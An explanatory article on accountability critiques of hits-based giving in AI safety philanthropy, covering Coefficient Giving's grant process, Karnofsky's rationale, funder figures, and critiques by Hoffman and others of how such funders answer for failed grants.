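# Accountability critiques of hits-based giving in AI safety philanthropy

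## How AI safety grants are made and who answers for them

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few very large successes will outweigh the failures. Holden Karnofsky described the policy in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, the funder he then led. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest donor to AI safety, the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Critics argue that a funder that expects many of its grants to fail is hard to hold accountable for any particular failure.

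Karnofsky explained hits-based giving with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so the safe grant is expected to prevent 500 deaths, and the risky one (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500. A funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. A hit is a grant that does enough good to make up for many failed grants, and in this example one success makes up for nine failures.

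*Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of Coefficient Giving's policy, mentions the same two grants and includes a caution. The staff suspect that their estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and they treat this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants when those estimates are uncertain.

Cost-effectiveness estimates are less reliable in AI safety than in most of what Coefficient funds. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives a working threshold for global health, which is that each dollar should produce about 2,000 times the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A near-certain 3,000-fold return meets that threshold, as does a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return. Coefficient describes these methods as most developed for health and wellbeing, where researchers can count deaths and measure incomes. AI safety grants mostly aim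 to reduce the risk of something that has not happened yet, and nobody can measure that reduction directly.

### The funders

Coefficient began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its leaders said in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they changed the name to signal their growing work with other donors. Most of the money still comes from Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. In September 2026, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient had given $7 billion to date and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. These totals cover every cause it supports, including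 global health and farm animal welfare.

The other funders that matter here are much smaller or much newer:

- Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs funds of its own.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), founded in 2019, organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit also founded in 2019, works on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.
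- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017. Its parent, EA Funds, closed it in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place.
- The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that came out of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring with a stake in the company of roughly 26%, as CSET (2025) reported.

The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the grant platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November. They cover only AI safety where the funders' own accounts allow it.

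| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025: sum of two public grant lists. 2026: planned spending on all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2026: Manifund's estimate |
| Longview | $60m | $200m | 2025: a staff member's figure. 2026: a target from a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2025: a figure from a community forum. 2026: the funder's stated ceiling for all its causes |
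| SFF | $35m | $64m | Published totals; the one for 2026 may still change |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | 2025: public grants database. 2026: a projection |

Manifund lists several more funders, and some money appears in two rows because funders give through one another. Even so, Coefficient accounted for roughly 70% of the 2025 dollars in the full list. Its share should fall in 2026 if the OpenAI Foundation and Longview come anywhere near their expected totals.

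Coefficient's 2025 figure is probably too low. In September 2026 it said it had committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and field-building (training, fellowships and new organisations), which is more than its database showed for its entire main AI fund. Manifund noted that a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which Coefficient announced in July 2026, was still missing from the database on 1 November. Coefficient often adds grants to the database months afterwards, which may explain some of the gap, but outsiders still have to judge the portfolio from an incomplete list.

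### The path of a grant

Most Coefficient Giving grants begin when a grantmaker, a staff member who finds, investigates and recommends grants, identifies a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. If the grantmaker remains interested, they send a short write-up to a manager or another senior colleague. *Grantmaking Process* calls this the "strong interest" stage. Coefficient includes it so that senior staff can raise their main questions before anyone asks the applicant for detailed paperwork. Staff often skip this stage for open applications, renewals of similar size, and discretionary grants, which certain senior staff can make from a small pool without the standard approval.

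The grantmaker then investigates, asking what the group would do with the money, why the work would matter, what could go wrong, and how the plan would change with a larger or smaller budget. The investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year commitments take four to six months.

The grantmaker then writes a fuller case and sends it to a manager and senior leadership, who discuss it and decide, often within one or two weeks. The applicant usually does not take part in that discussion. Senior leaders formally approve grants, but Coefficient Giving acknowledges that they often defer to the staff who know a cause best, and it cites one grant that went from proposal to approval in three days. So very few people, sometimes only one, may in effect decide a grant.

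After that, Coefficient usually pays through another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a host charity from which donors recommend grants). The paying body carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision, but more than 99.5% of the grants that reached this point have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked for the change. In 2024, the median wait for payment was 22 days for US nonprofits and 76 days for overseas universities.

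One of the host charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, makes grants in this area only when Coefficient Giving recommends them. This last step is not an independent review of the grant's merits. The foundation requires written reports from some grantees for its own legal compliance, but Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* advises grantees to "spend minimal time" on them, because Coefficient's staff typically never see them and do not use them in renewal decisions.

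Coefficient Giving requires no formal written reports by default. Instead, the grantmaker typically asks for an update about every six months, by phone or with a form, though some small grants get no check-in. As a grant nears its end, a grantee eligible for renewal goes through another investigation, with more attention to progress than the first time. In guidance for one group of grantees, Coefficient Giving says it often funds a final year at the same level when it declines to renew, but it doesn't promise to do so.

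Renewals can turn a small bet into a large one. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Cohorts now have around 100 fellows, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving presents this as evidence that early bets compound. MATS is a good example of the policy working as intended, but the funder chose the example, and a list of successes cannot show how often similar bets failed.

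Check-ins and renewals are the main sources of feedback, meaning information about results that reaches the funder in time to change later decisions. Coefficient's grantmakers also forecast a grant's chances of success and track those forecasts over time. This feedback builds up slowly when most grants fail. Suppose a funder makes ten independent grants, each with Karnofsky's 10% chance of a hit. All ten will fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the grantmaker was badly overconfident and the true chance was only 1%, all ten will fail about 90% of the time. Ten failures in a row should therefore lower the funder's confidence somewhat, but they are far from enough to show that the grantmaker was wrong. *Swinging for the Fences*, Good Ventures' short version of the policy, concedes that it is harder to learn from an approach in which failures are common.

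SFF relied on twelve part-time recommenders in its main 2026 round, and it also lets about 40 people approve faster grants from individual budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and does not answer most proposals. The OpenAI Foundation does not take applications for AI safety work, and as of 1 November it had not published the list of grants it called nearly final in June.

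### To whom a foundation answers

Accountability means having to explain decisions to someone who can judge them and penalize bad ones. A funder can explain its decisions without facing penalties for bad ones. For instance, Coefficient publishes a basic rationale for its grants by default, but most readers can do nothing about a grant they think is foolish.

Moskovitz and Tuna could stop funding Coefficient's recommendations at any time, and no one else has comparable power over it. But they are two people, and they have backed the hits-based approach from the start. Outside donors may gain influence as their share of the funding grows. In his letter for 2025, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicted that working with them would bring a "somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution, and he wanted to preserve the freedom to make odd-looking bets. Longview answers more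 directly to its donors, since most of the money it moves belongs to the people it advises. It sends those donors reports on its private funds but does not publish them.

Rob Reich, a political theorist, argued in Boston Review that foundations are not accountable to customers, as companies are, or to voters, as politicians are. The people who receive a foundation's grants don't pay for them, so nobody can punish poor work by taking their business elsewhere, and citizens cannot vote the trustees out. Reich quoted the American judge Richard Posner, who called a perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody."

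Grantees are well placed to see a funder's mistakes, but they have strong reasons to keep quiet because they may need another grant. Reich observed, with slight exaggeration, that new foundation officers are surprised to be treated as the smartest and best-looking people in the room. Coefficient acknowledges that funders struggle to get honest criticism, and it offers grantees a confidential complaints channel run by an outside organisation. The channel is for breaches of ethical or professional standards, so a grantee who simply thinks Coefficient is backing the wrong research would have to tell the people who decide on renewals.

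The public has a financial stake as well. Donors to American foundations get tax relief, and Reich put the cost of all charitable tax subsidies to the US Treasury at $53.7 billion in 2011. The law requires little in return. A foundation must pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, which can include its running costs, and file a tax form with basic facts about its trustees, salaries and assets. It does not have to evaluate its grants or publish the results.

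The remaining pressure on a funder comes from the field itself, because a funder needs the good opinion of researchers, other funders, journalists and prospective recruits. *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, objected that his view of accountability was too formalistic, because informal pressure also constrains powerful institutions. SFF's 2026 round offers some support for this. Its process provoked a backlash from some of its own evaluators, and SFF now consults a panel of outside organisations on disputed grants, though the panel has no decision-making power.

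Informal pressure also works less well when the people applying it depend on the same few fortunes. Moskovitz's money reaches the field through Coefficient, SFF and a newer grant round called Lightcone Commons, so a researcher who falls out with one funder may worry about the others. Many of these fortunes also depend on the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), the founder of Manifund suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well. Coefficient has adopted one safeguard, which no regulator or other outside body required. Since October 2026, its default has been to give the Against Malaria Foundation its equity in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it backs, so that its policy funding stays independent of any financial interest.

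Reich still saw a role for foundations, because he thought their freedom from customers and voters allowed them to run long, risky experiments that companies and governments avoid. Good Ventures defends hits-based giving for much the same reason. Critics reply that the policy weakens the few checks foundations still face. They argue that a funder who expects failure gets little useful feedback from it and can repeat the same mistakes for years. They also argue that permission to act without strong evidence becomes an excuse for thin investigation, and that reliance on trusted people favours insiders, because funders tend to trust friends and people who share their opinions. Finally, they call the policy unfalsifiable, because it predicts many failures and an occasional hit at no particular date, so no outcome could count against it.

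## The case for funding projects that will probably fail

Karnofsky expected much of this criticism when he published his essay through Open Philanthropy in April 2016. He wrote that the organisation would sometimes back ideas that contradicted conventional wisdom and had little clear evidence behind them, and that some people would conclude its staff were overconfident and had not done enough research. He thought a funder looking for hits had to accept this, and he was willing to consider grants with more than a 90% chance of failure. His main premise was that he suspected a few enormous successes account for a large share of the good philanthropy does.

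### Three arguments for risky grants

Expected value alone does not favour risky grants over safe ones, so Karnofsky needed other reasons to think that the best grants would often be risky. He began with history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, a rapid spread of high-yielding crops that may have saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative foundations in the United States spent heavily on long-term legal projects with no way of predicting success, and the political scientist Steven Teles argued that these projects profoundly changed the legal profession. Karnofsky reasoned that a funder with one success of this size and many similar projects that failed would still have done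 very well per dollar.

Karnofsky's second argument was that philanthropists can fund work that other institutions can't. They have less money than governments and investors, but nobody expects them to earn a return or to win over the general public. They can therefore fund unproven ideas, wait decades for results, and support work whose importance only a specialist would recognise. Berger applied the same argument to AI in 2026, when he told Smith that governments would not move as fast as philanthropy and that companies should not necessarily regulate themselves. This explains why foundations can take unusual risks, but it gives no reason to think they will choose good ones, and the same freedom worried Reich.

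Karnofsky's third argument compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which investors back many young companies and expect the gains from a few to cover the losses on the rest. At a New York event recorded by Open Philanthropy (2017), he imagined ten big bets, of which nine "fail miserably and even comically" and the tenth goes very well. He thought the approach might suit foundations even better than investors, because foundations have fewer constraints. But investors eventually learn from their returns which companies succeeded, whereas a foundation has to work out for itself whether a grant did any good.

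### The rules Karnofsky rejected

Karnofsky listed seven rules that he considered sensible for many decisions but wrong for hits-based giving. He rejected any rule that would systematically discourage the largest successes he could imagine.

Karnofsky would not require strong evidence before making a grant. Good evidence usually takes long, well-funded work to produce, so an idea that already has it has probably attracted other donors. Policy work and scientific research are also hard to test in advance. Teles and Mark Schmitt argued similarly in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that political events change too unpredictably for standard evaluation methods and that judging advocacy is a craft. Karnofsky also would not insist on a high probability of success, because a funder usually needs strong evidence to justify claiming one.

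He favored consulting experts without deferring to them. A funder who follows expert opinion is unlikely to find neglected problems, and early work that changes expert opinion could itself be a hit. Still, he thought it would be a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with the funder.

He would not avoid controversy either. A small grant can have a large effect if it helps to change social norms or the minds of powerful people, but such work tends to attract opponents. In a talk transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), he recalled that the makers of the contraceptive pill first had to advertise it for another purpose, with a warning that women could not get pregnant while taking it. He conceded that the usual arguments for avoiding conflict, such as the money wasted when two groups oppose each other, were reasons to prefer GiveWell's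 recommended charities.

Karnofsky did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that staff would think ahead to the public explanation and avoid good ideas that were too complicated to summarise. Open Philanthropy therefore had the grantmaker argue for the grant in an internal document, which other employees adapted for the public after senior staff had approved the basic idea.

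Karnofsky was also unwilling to put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. If he barred his friends from advising him or seeking grants, he would lose input from some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He accepted that friendships made it harder to judge grants objectively. But if a handful of projects would produce most of the good, he thought it would be worse to miss one because a friend had suggested it.

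The last rule he rejected was to avoid looking overconfident and underinformed. His ideal hit was an extremely important idea that most of the world did not yet appreciate. He expected outsiders to see such a grant as speculation, based on thin evidence and the shared opinions of a small group, and he admitted a real risk that they would be right.

If brilliant grants and careless ones can look the same from outside, a funder can dismiss almost any criticism as the normal reaction to an unpopular idea. That makes it important for the funder to check its own decisions well.

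### The safeguards

Karnofsky relied most on deep knowledge. He warned that a funder who understood a field only superficially would tend either to duplicate other donors' work or to pick up projects they had turned down for good reasons. Open Philanthropy would instead hire people who knew a field thoroughly, or build close trust with someone who did. He wanted very few people to make each decision, because he thought compromises among many people were likely to be reasonable but unlikely to be exceptional. Later that year, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given major weight to the judgment of individual leaders and grantmakers.

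He also suggested comparing the most good a project could plausibly do, if it achieved all its long-term goals, with the most damage it could plausibly do if it were misguided. Greater potential damage calls for more caution and a longer search for counterarguments.

To limit the effect of friendships, staff were expected to always tell decision-makers about relevant connections. They were also to look for the strongest counterarguments, ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgment, and consult colleagues without such ties. Where practical, key staff were to understand the most important questions themselves instead of relying on friends and advisers.

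Karnofsky tried to distinguish what he called a hits-based mentality from arrogance, meaning overconfidence from too little investigation and reflection. He expected a good hits-based funder to admit its uncertainty and work hard to understand the case against its own ideas. He also expected it to treat people with respect and never use deception or coercion, however important it thought the cause was.

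By June 2017 the funder had added numerical rules. Karnofsky said at the San Francisco event that he and Tuna wanted about 50% of each grantmaker's spending to go to grants the two of them found convincing. Another 40% could go to grants they thought might convince them if they knew more, and the last 10% to grants that made no sense to them. Grantmakers were already writing forecasts for their grants, and the organisation planned to check whether events they had called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

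Most of these safeguards work only inside the organisation. The people who approve a grant hear about the friendships behind it and decide whether the grantmaker has looked hard enough for counterarguments. Outsiders can see whether a funder admits doubt in public, but they can't easily tell how well it investigated. Karnofsky wanted public write-ups to give the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process. He acknowledged that they would often leave readers unsure whether a grant was wise, and would not always give donors who did not already trust Open Philanthropy enough reason to do so. In August 2017, according to a footnote added to the essay, the organisation stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with its partner organisations, which made that safeguard harder for outsiders to check.

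Karnofsky foresaw the charges of thin investigation and favouritism towards insiders, and gave at least a partial answer to each. He said less about whether the policy could be proved wrong, and did not specify how many failures, or how many years without a hit, should lead a funder to abandon it.

### Successes without the failures

The historical argument has a selection problem, which Karnofsky had noticed years earlier. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012), he went through a casebook of 100 leading foundation projects since 1900 and complained that it contained no failures. He wrote that nobody could get a real sense of what had worked without knowing how many failures accompanied each success.

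In a footnote to the 2016 essay, he accepted that there might be some survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by its successes, but replied that his examples came from a fairly small pool. He argued that before their famous gifts, the donors would probably all have appeared on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. This reasonably answers the worry that he had searched through thousands of obscure donors to find three lucky ones. It doesn't address how many failed grants each donor made, which determines whether the successes were worth the total cost.

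Open Philanthropy's own historical research did not fill the gap. *History of Philanthropy* (2022) describes a programme of case studies that focused on apparent successes, and reports that reviewing this history made the organisation "more ambitious." Reading about successes would probably have had that effect whatever the failure rate. The document lists no commissioned studies of the Green Revolution, the pill or the conservative legal movement.

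Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposed a better test. A researcher would take the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up the good done by their largest successes, and divide it by the foundations' total spending. Wildeford said he would be pretty convinced by hits-based giving if the result were about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. He offered $1,500 for the work, later raised it to $2,000, and found a volunteer. But in August 2017 he reported that the study was not feasible in that form, because most of the foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that did exist typically began after 2000.

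When someone at the San Francisco event asked Karnofsky whether hits-based giving had a better record than giving based on measured results, he said he did not know. He said the return was impossible to work out in practice because the failures were too hard to find, but he thought there had been enough big successes to make the approach worth trying. The historical examples support that view, though they can't show that the approach beats safer giving on average.

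His 2012 notes contain another reason for caution. Of the 100 projects in the casebook, 78 dated from after 1950, but only five of those were among the 14 he found most impressive. The other nine came from the 22 older projects. He suggested that governments had since taken over much of the work that early foundations did, which would leave fewer easy opportunities. Older projects have also had more time to show results. A modern funder therefore can't assume that it will find hits as often as Rockefeller's staff did. However, crowding was not much of a problem in AI safety in 2015, when very few donors were interested.

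### How two of the hits happened

The Green Revolution was less of a gamble than a short summary suggests. John Ferrell, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's health work in Mexico, spent years urging it to fund farming there. Before committing, the foundation sent three agricultural experts on a two-month survey, and the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965* records that they drove 5,000 miles. Toenniessen (2016), in *A Practitioner's History of the Green Revolution*, explains that Ferrell had hoped to copy a successful programme of farm demonstrations in the American South. That programme drew on half a century of field research, and the experts found that Mexico had nothing comparable, so the foundation paid for research first.

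Feedback also came quickly. Field research began in 1943, and five years later Mexico could do without imported maize for the first time in 35 years. By 1950, new varieties that resisted rust, a fungal disease, made up more than 60% of the country's wheat crop. The foundation expanded the programme because of this early success, and its best-known wheat varieties did not reach farmers until 1962. Nobody in 1943 could have proved that the work would help to feed India, so Karnofsky was right that a demand for proof would have killed it. But the foundation investigated before it started and had measurable results within five years, long before the outcome that made the programme famous.

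The conservative legal movement fits his argument better. According to a review of Teles's book in Philanthropy Daily, the heads of three conservative foundations practised "spread betting," giving small grants to many people knowing that most would fail. They also stayed in their jobs for decades, so they could wait for results.

Even here, frank criticism of the failures was important, and the movement's funders could benefit from it while still tolerating failure. City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*, another review of the book, recounts how the first conservative law groups struggled to escape the charge that they were fronts for business. In the late 1970s, the conservative activist Michael Horowitz circulated a highly critical report on them, which became a blueprint for the more successful groups that followed. *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public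 Interest Law"* (Southworth, 2005) quotes a memo in which Horowitz wrote that describing these groups as dominated by business was "not wide of the mark" for many of them.

Karnofsky noted that he had picked his examples for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good. But a hit has to do good to make up for failed grants, and conservatives and liberals will disagree about whether the legal movement did good. His simple example also leaves out the serious harm that some risky grants may do. If the risky $1 million grant had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths but also a 10% chance of causing 2,500, its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 250, half that of the safe grant.

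### Estimating small chances

The expected value of a risky grant is also much more sensitive to errors in its estimated chance of success. If the real chance of success for Karnofsky's risky grant is 1% instead of 10%, its expected value falls from 500 deaths prevented to 50. The same error of nine percentage points on the safe grant would lower its chance of success from 100% to 91%, and its expected value only from 500 to 455.

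A grantmaker who compares a hundred long shots and funds those with the highest estimates will tend to pick the ones they have overrated. Wildeford worried that hits-based giving with poor selection would amount to "random giving" and do about as much good as the average project in a field, which may be less than the best global poverty charities do.

The written predictions help with this only up to a point. Karnofsky's example was a grant for animal welfare campaigns in India, where a grantmaker might give an 80% chance that at least one company would make a major pledge within two years. The funder can check that fairly soon. He said predictions were especially hard for global catastrophic risks, so for AI the funder would forecast how many people would be working on safety and how many papers its technical advisers would consider good. A grantmaker could predict all of this accurately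 and still badly misjudge the small probability that the research would prevent a catastrophe, which is what justifies the grant.

### Berger's revision

Open Philanthropy's leaders have since changed their minds about where the best grants are likely to be. In *Four Lessons From $4 Billion in Impact-focused Giving*, Berger wrote in late 2025 that he had once expected the best grants to form a "barbell." At one end were low-risk grants, such as those to well-studied health charities, where good feedback lets a funder learn and improve. At the other were long shots with enormous potential benefits. He had thought that grants in the middle were best avoided because they combined some risk and weaker feedback with too little upside.

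Berger now believes that a funder can find excellent grants at any level of risk, including the middle. He explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that other funders' long record in global health research and his own organisation's results in areas such as housing policy had persuaded him. Karnofsky had cited policy and scientific research as work that is too hard to test for a funder to demand strong evidence in advance. Berger puts many policy and research grants in the middle of the risk range, with looser feedback than a malaria net programme but enough of a track record to compare with one. A funder can therefore look for large effects without giving up most of its feedback, at least in some fields.

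He did not extend this to AI safety, arguing in the same article that the potential benefits of long shots, especially grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, can more than make up for the lack of learning. In his letter for 2025, published by Coefficient Giving, he recalled that the early AI safety grants felt "highly speculative" and that many of the grantees who became most important had not looked important at first. He told Smith that those bets now "look quite prescient," and he counts MATS among the successes.

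## The case that this approach removes the checks on a funder

Critics distrust judgements like Berger's, that the early AI bets look prescient, because they come from an organisation judging its own choices. Their strongest argument, which doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, is a worry about what happens when a funder adopts all of Karnofsky's rules together. He defended the rules one at a time, and most of them are reasonable on their own.

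### How the four charges fit together

People can judge a decision by its results or by the reasons for it, and hits-based giving makes results much less informative. A grantmaker who expected a grant to succeed has to explain why it failed. One who gave it a 10% chance does not, because failure was always the most likely outcome. A long run of failures should still lower a funder's confidence, but nobody has to ask why any particular grant failed, and a funder would probably learn most from that question. A hit, meanwhile, looks like proof of good judgement, even though a careless funder who makes enough grants will sometimes get lucky.

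That leaves the funder's reasons for a grant as a way to judge it. If a failed grant was a good bet, the original case for it should still look good to a knowledgeable reader years later, but the reader has to be able to see that case. According to Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, the organisation generally published in-depth write-ups of its grants until September 2016. Karnofsky (2016) announced the end of this practice that month, five months after the essay on hits, in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. His reasons were practical. Two blog posts on why AI risk was a promising cause had taken him more than 70 hours and still only outlined the case. In some fields, publishing a grantee's plans could also help its opponents.

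Karnofsky added that because the organisation could no longer make its full case to the general public, the public offered few helpful criticisms, which made publishing less worthwhile. The organisation relied mainly on criticism from the communities that knew its causes best. This should worry a funder because explaining less makes outside criticism less useful, which in turn gives the funder less reason to explain anything. In AI safety, many of the people who know the subject best also receive the funder's money or hope to.

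A funder without clear results or public arguments to go on will tend to choose applicants it trusts. In the essay on hits, Karnofsky's ideal grant began with a trusted staff member who was very excited about someone whose approach few others appreciated. He planned to question staff closely at first and to scrutinise them less as trust grew. When results take years, that trust has to rest largely on how well people explain themselves and how sensible their opinions seem to the person judging them. This favours people who already share the funder's outlook, even when nobody is doing a favour for a friend. Their advantage grows over time, because a funded researcher can show papers, colleagues and references at the next application that a stranger with an equally good idea lacks.

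Under these rules, every outcome has an innocent explanation. If a grant fails, most grants were expected to fail. If experts object, good ideas are often unpopular at first. If the public explanation is unconvincing, the real case was too complicated to summarise. If the money goes mainly to people the staff already knew, those people were the best placed to find hits. If a project succeeds, the success is taken as evidence that the policy works. Each explanation will sometimes be true, so even the funder will struggle to notice when one is false. Karnofsky treats it as a warning sign when no experienced person agrees with the funder, but this offers little protection, because a funder that pays many of a field's experts can nearly always find one who does.

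### Hoffman's confidence game

In the April 2017 essay *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, former GiveWell employee Ben Hoffman compared effective altruism to a child who had begun rewarding herself. The three-year-old's parents had given her a chart and promised her stickers for good behaviour, and one morning they found her covering the chart with stickers herself.

Hoffman compared the conduct of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy to a confidence game, by which he meant any arrangement where someone gains other people's trust and uses it to attract more and more investment. His main example was Bernie Madoff, who reported invented profits to his investors, most of whom then left their money with him. Hoffman objected that the two organizations kept using their reputation to gain further support without showing that they had earned that reputation. He did not accuse either of stealing,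 and he thought some arrangements of this kind were harmless.

Hoffman described three steps. GiveWell first asked donors to trust it to choose between existing charities. Then, through the project that became Open Philanthropy, it began helping to design new programmes. Finally, in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in a deal that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Hoffman also criticised this deal in a separate essay. Each step required more faith in the staff's judgement than the last, and in Hoffman's view the main evidence for that judgement was the money and attention the previous step had attracted. GiveWell measured its own impact by visits to its website and by donations that followed its recommendations. A later forum post, *Feedback from where*, raised a similar worry about Giving What We Can's focus on the number of people who pledged part of their income to charity.

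VillageReach, a charity that worked on immunisation in Mozambique, was one of Hoffman's main examples. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, and its recommendation brought the charity over $2 million. GiveWell later stopped recommending VillageReach and told Hoffman by email that it had found problems with the expansion and reasons to doubt its original conclusion about the pilot. GiveWell's impact page still counted the $2 million. Hoffman argued that money sent to a charity GiveWell no longer believed in should count as a cost.

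The example is less damaging than it first looks, because GiveWell did publish the bad news, although it did not take the money off its total. A reader found a GiveWell blog post from March 2012 that had raised "significant questions" about the original evidence, and Hoffman accepted that people who followed the blog would probably have noticed. A month earlier, Karnofsky (2012) had also reported in *Accountability in Philanthropy* that VillageReach's hope of getting the government to take over its model had not worked out.

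Hoffman wanted donors to see audited results before they gave the same people more responsibility. He noted that GiveWell had stopped commissioning outside reviews in August 2013, promising to resume eventually, and had not done so by the time he wrote. He admitted that waiting for audits would slow down good programmes, but he thought that without audits most of the money would go to worthless ones. He gave no figures for this.

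### The replies to Hoffman

Several readers thought GiveWell had earned its trust by publishing its reasoning. One commenter in the forum thread on *Effective altruism is self-recommending* argued that an adviser's record of good decisions is reason enough to follow its advice, because it shows that the donor will probably do better that way than by choosing alone. Showing how much good a donation will do would take a record of good outcomes. The commenter conceded that a community that judges advice by whether it sounds sensible is vulnerable to groupthink, and that reviews of past recommendations would help. Hoffman answered that GiveWell had made its work easy to check, and that many people wrongly inferred from this that GiveWell had checked the work itself. The commenter admitted never having thought to ask.

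This reply works better for GiveWell than for Open Philanthropy's AI grants. GiveWell looked for charities it could justify recommending with public information. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was choosing which grants to explain in detail, so readers judged its decisions from a sample it had picked.

The forum thread also included a dispute about malaria nets. The Against Malaria Foundation had collected figures on malaria cases where it distributed nets, but GiveWell had not analysed them closely because the data were poor. Hoffman objected that GiveWell had stopped checking whether the nets worked. A commenter replied that randomised trials had already settled this, and that a rise in malaria after a distribution would not have shown that nets were useless, because malaria rates change for many reasons. Hoffman thought an effect large enough to appear in trials should usually be visible when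 a charity distributes nets on a huge scale, and he had seen no calculation showing otherwise.

The commenter had the stronger argument about bed nets, because weak data shouldn't overturn strong data. But that argument depends on having strong data from trials, and no one can run a trial to test whether a research grant lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. An AI safety funder therefore has more reason than GiveWell to look at whatever imperfect evidence comes in afterwards.

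One reader on Hoffman's site thought Good Ventures could judge Open Philanthropy's work for itself. Its staff and donors could question Open Philanthropy directly and assess most grants within about two years, before the foundation had spent a tenth of what it eventually intended to give. That is a check on the funder, but a private one, and two years is usually too short to see whether an AI safety grant has made anyone safer.

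Another reader asked why a funder that moves to projects with higher expected value shouldn't conclude that it has become more effective. Hoffman said the funder should raise its estimate of its own effectiveness somewhat, but that it might simply have become more credulous. This is a serious problem for hits-based giving, because a funder can raise its opinion of its own effectiveness just by choosing projects with larger hoped-for benefits, years before any of them has succeeded.

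Some people in the forum thread also suggested that a few full-time decision-makers might choose causes better than many separate donors. Hoffman thought anyone who believed this should argue for it openly. In his experience, the movement's leaders usually just observed that people seemed eager to trust them.

### The philosopher's question

In 2018, a philosopher of science wrote on a forum for effective altruists about trying to find out why Open Philanthropy had granted $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematical side of AI risk. The grant was more than twice the size of a typical starting grant from the European Research Council (about €1.5 million), which is among the most prestigious awards for researchers in Europe.

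Open Philanthropy had published a long explanation of an earlier $500,000 grant to MIRI. This grant was more than seven times as large, but Open Philanthropy published only a short note, which cited an anonymous expert's high opinion of a MIRI paper called "Logical Induction." When the philosopher asked what criteria Open Philanthropy had used, the staff replied that they had relied largely on the expert's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name.

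The philosopher was willing to assume that AI risk was an important problem. But a research project also needs a workable method and people who can carry it out. The philosopher wanted a panel to judge both, because a single reviewer may be biased or miss something.

A commenter who did not speak for Open Philanthropy answered that this misunderstood how the organisation worked, and quoted passages from Karnofsky's essay on hits about written justifications and looking overconfident. The philosopher replied that knowing how a funder works does not show that its method is good, since an ineffective charity could publish the same principles. This seems right, because Karnofsky's rules explain why a good grant might come with a poor explanation but give no reason to believe that this grant was good. Another commenter, who preferred Open Philanthropy's approach over a panel, agreed that the general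 policy did not settle whether Open Philanthropy had been open enough about this grant.

The first commenter's better argument was that no suitable panel existed, because Open Philanthropy was trying to create a new field. Most experts in machine learning could judge whether a technique was practical in the near term, but they had no special skill in forecasting much more advanced AI. The philosopher thought specialists could still judge whether an idea was promising, even if nobody could yet say whether it was true. Alfred Wegener was far too confident when he proposed continental drift in 1912, but his theory was worth pursuing and it was clear how to pursue it.

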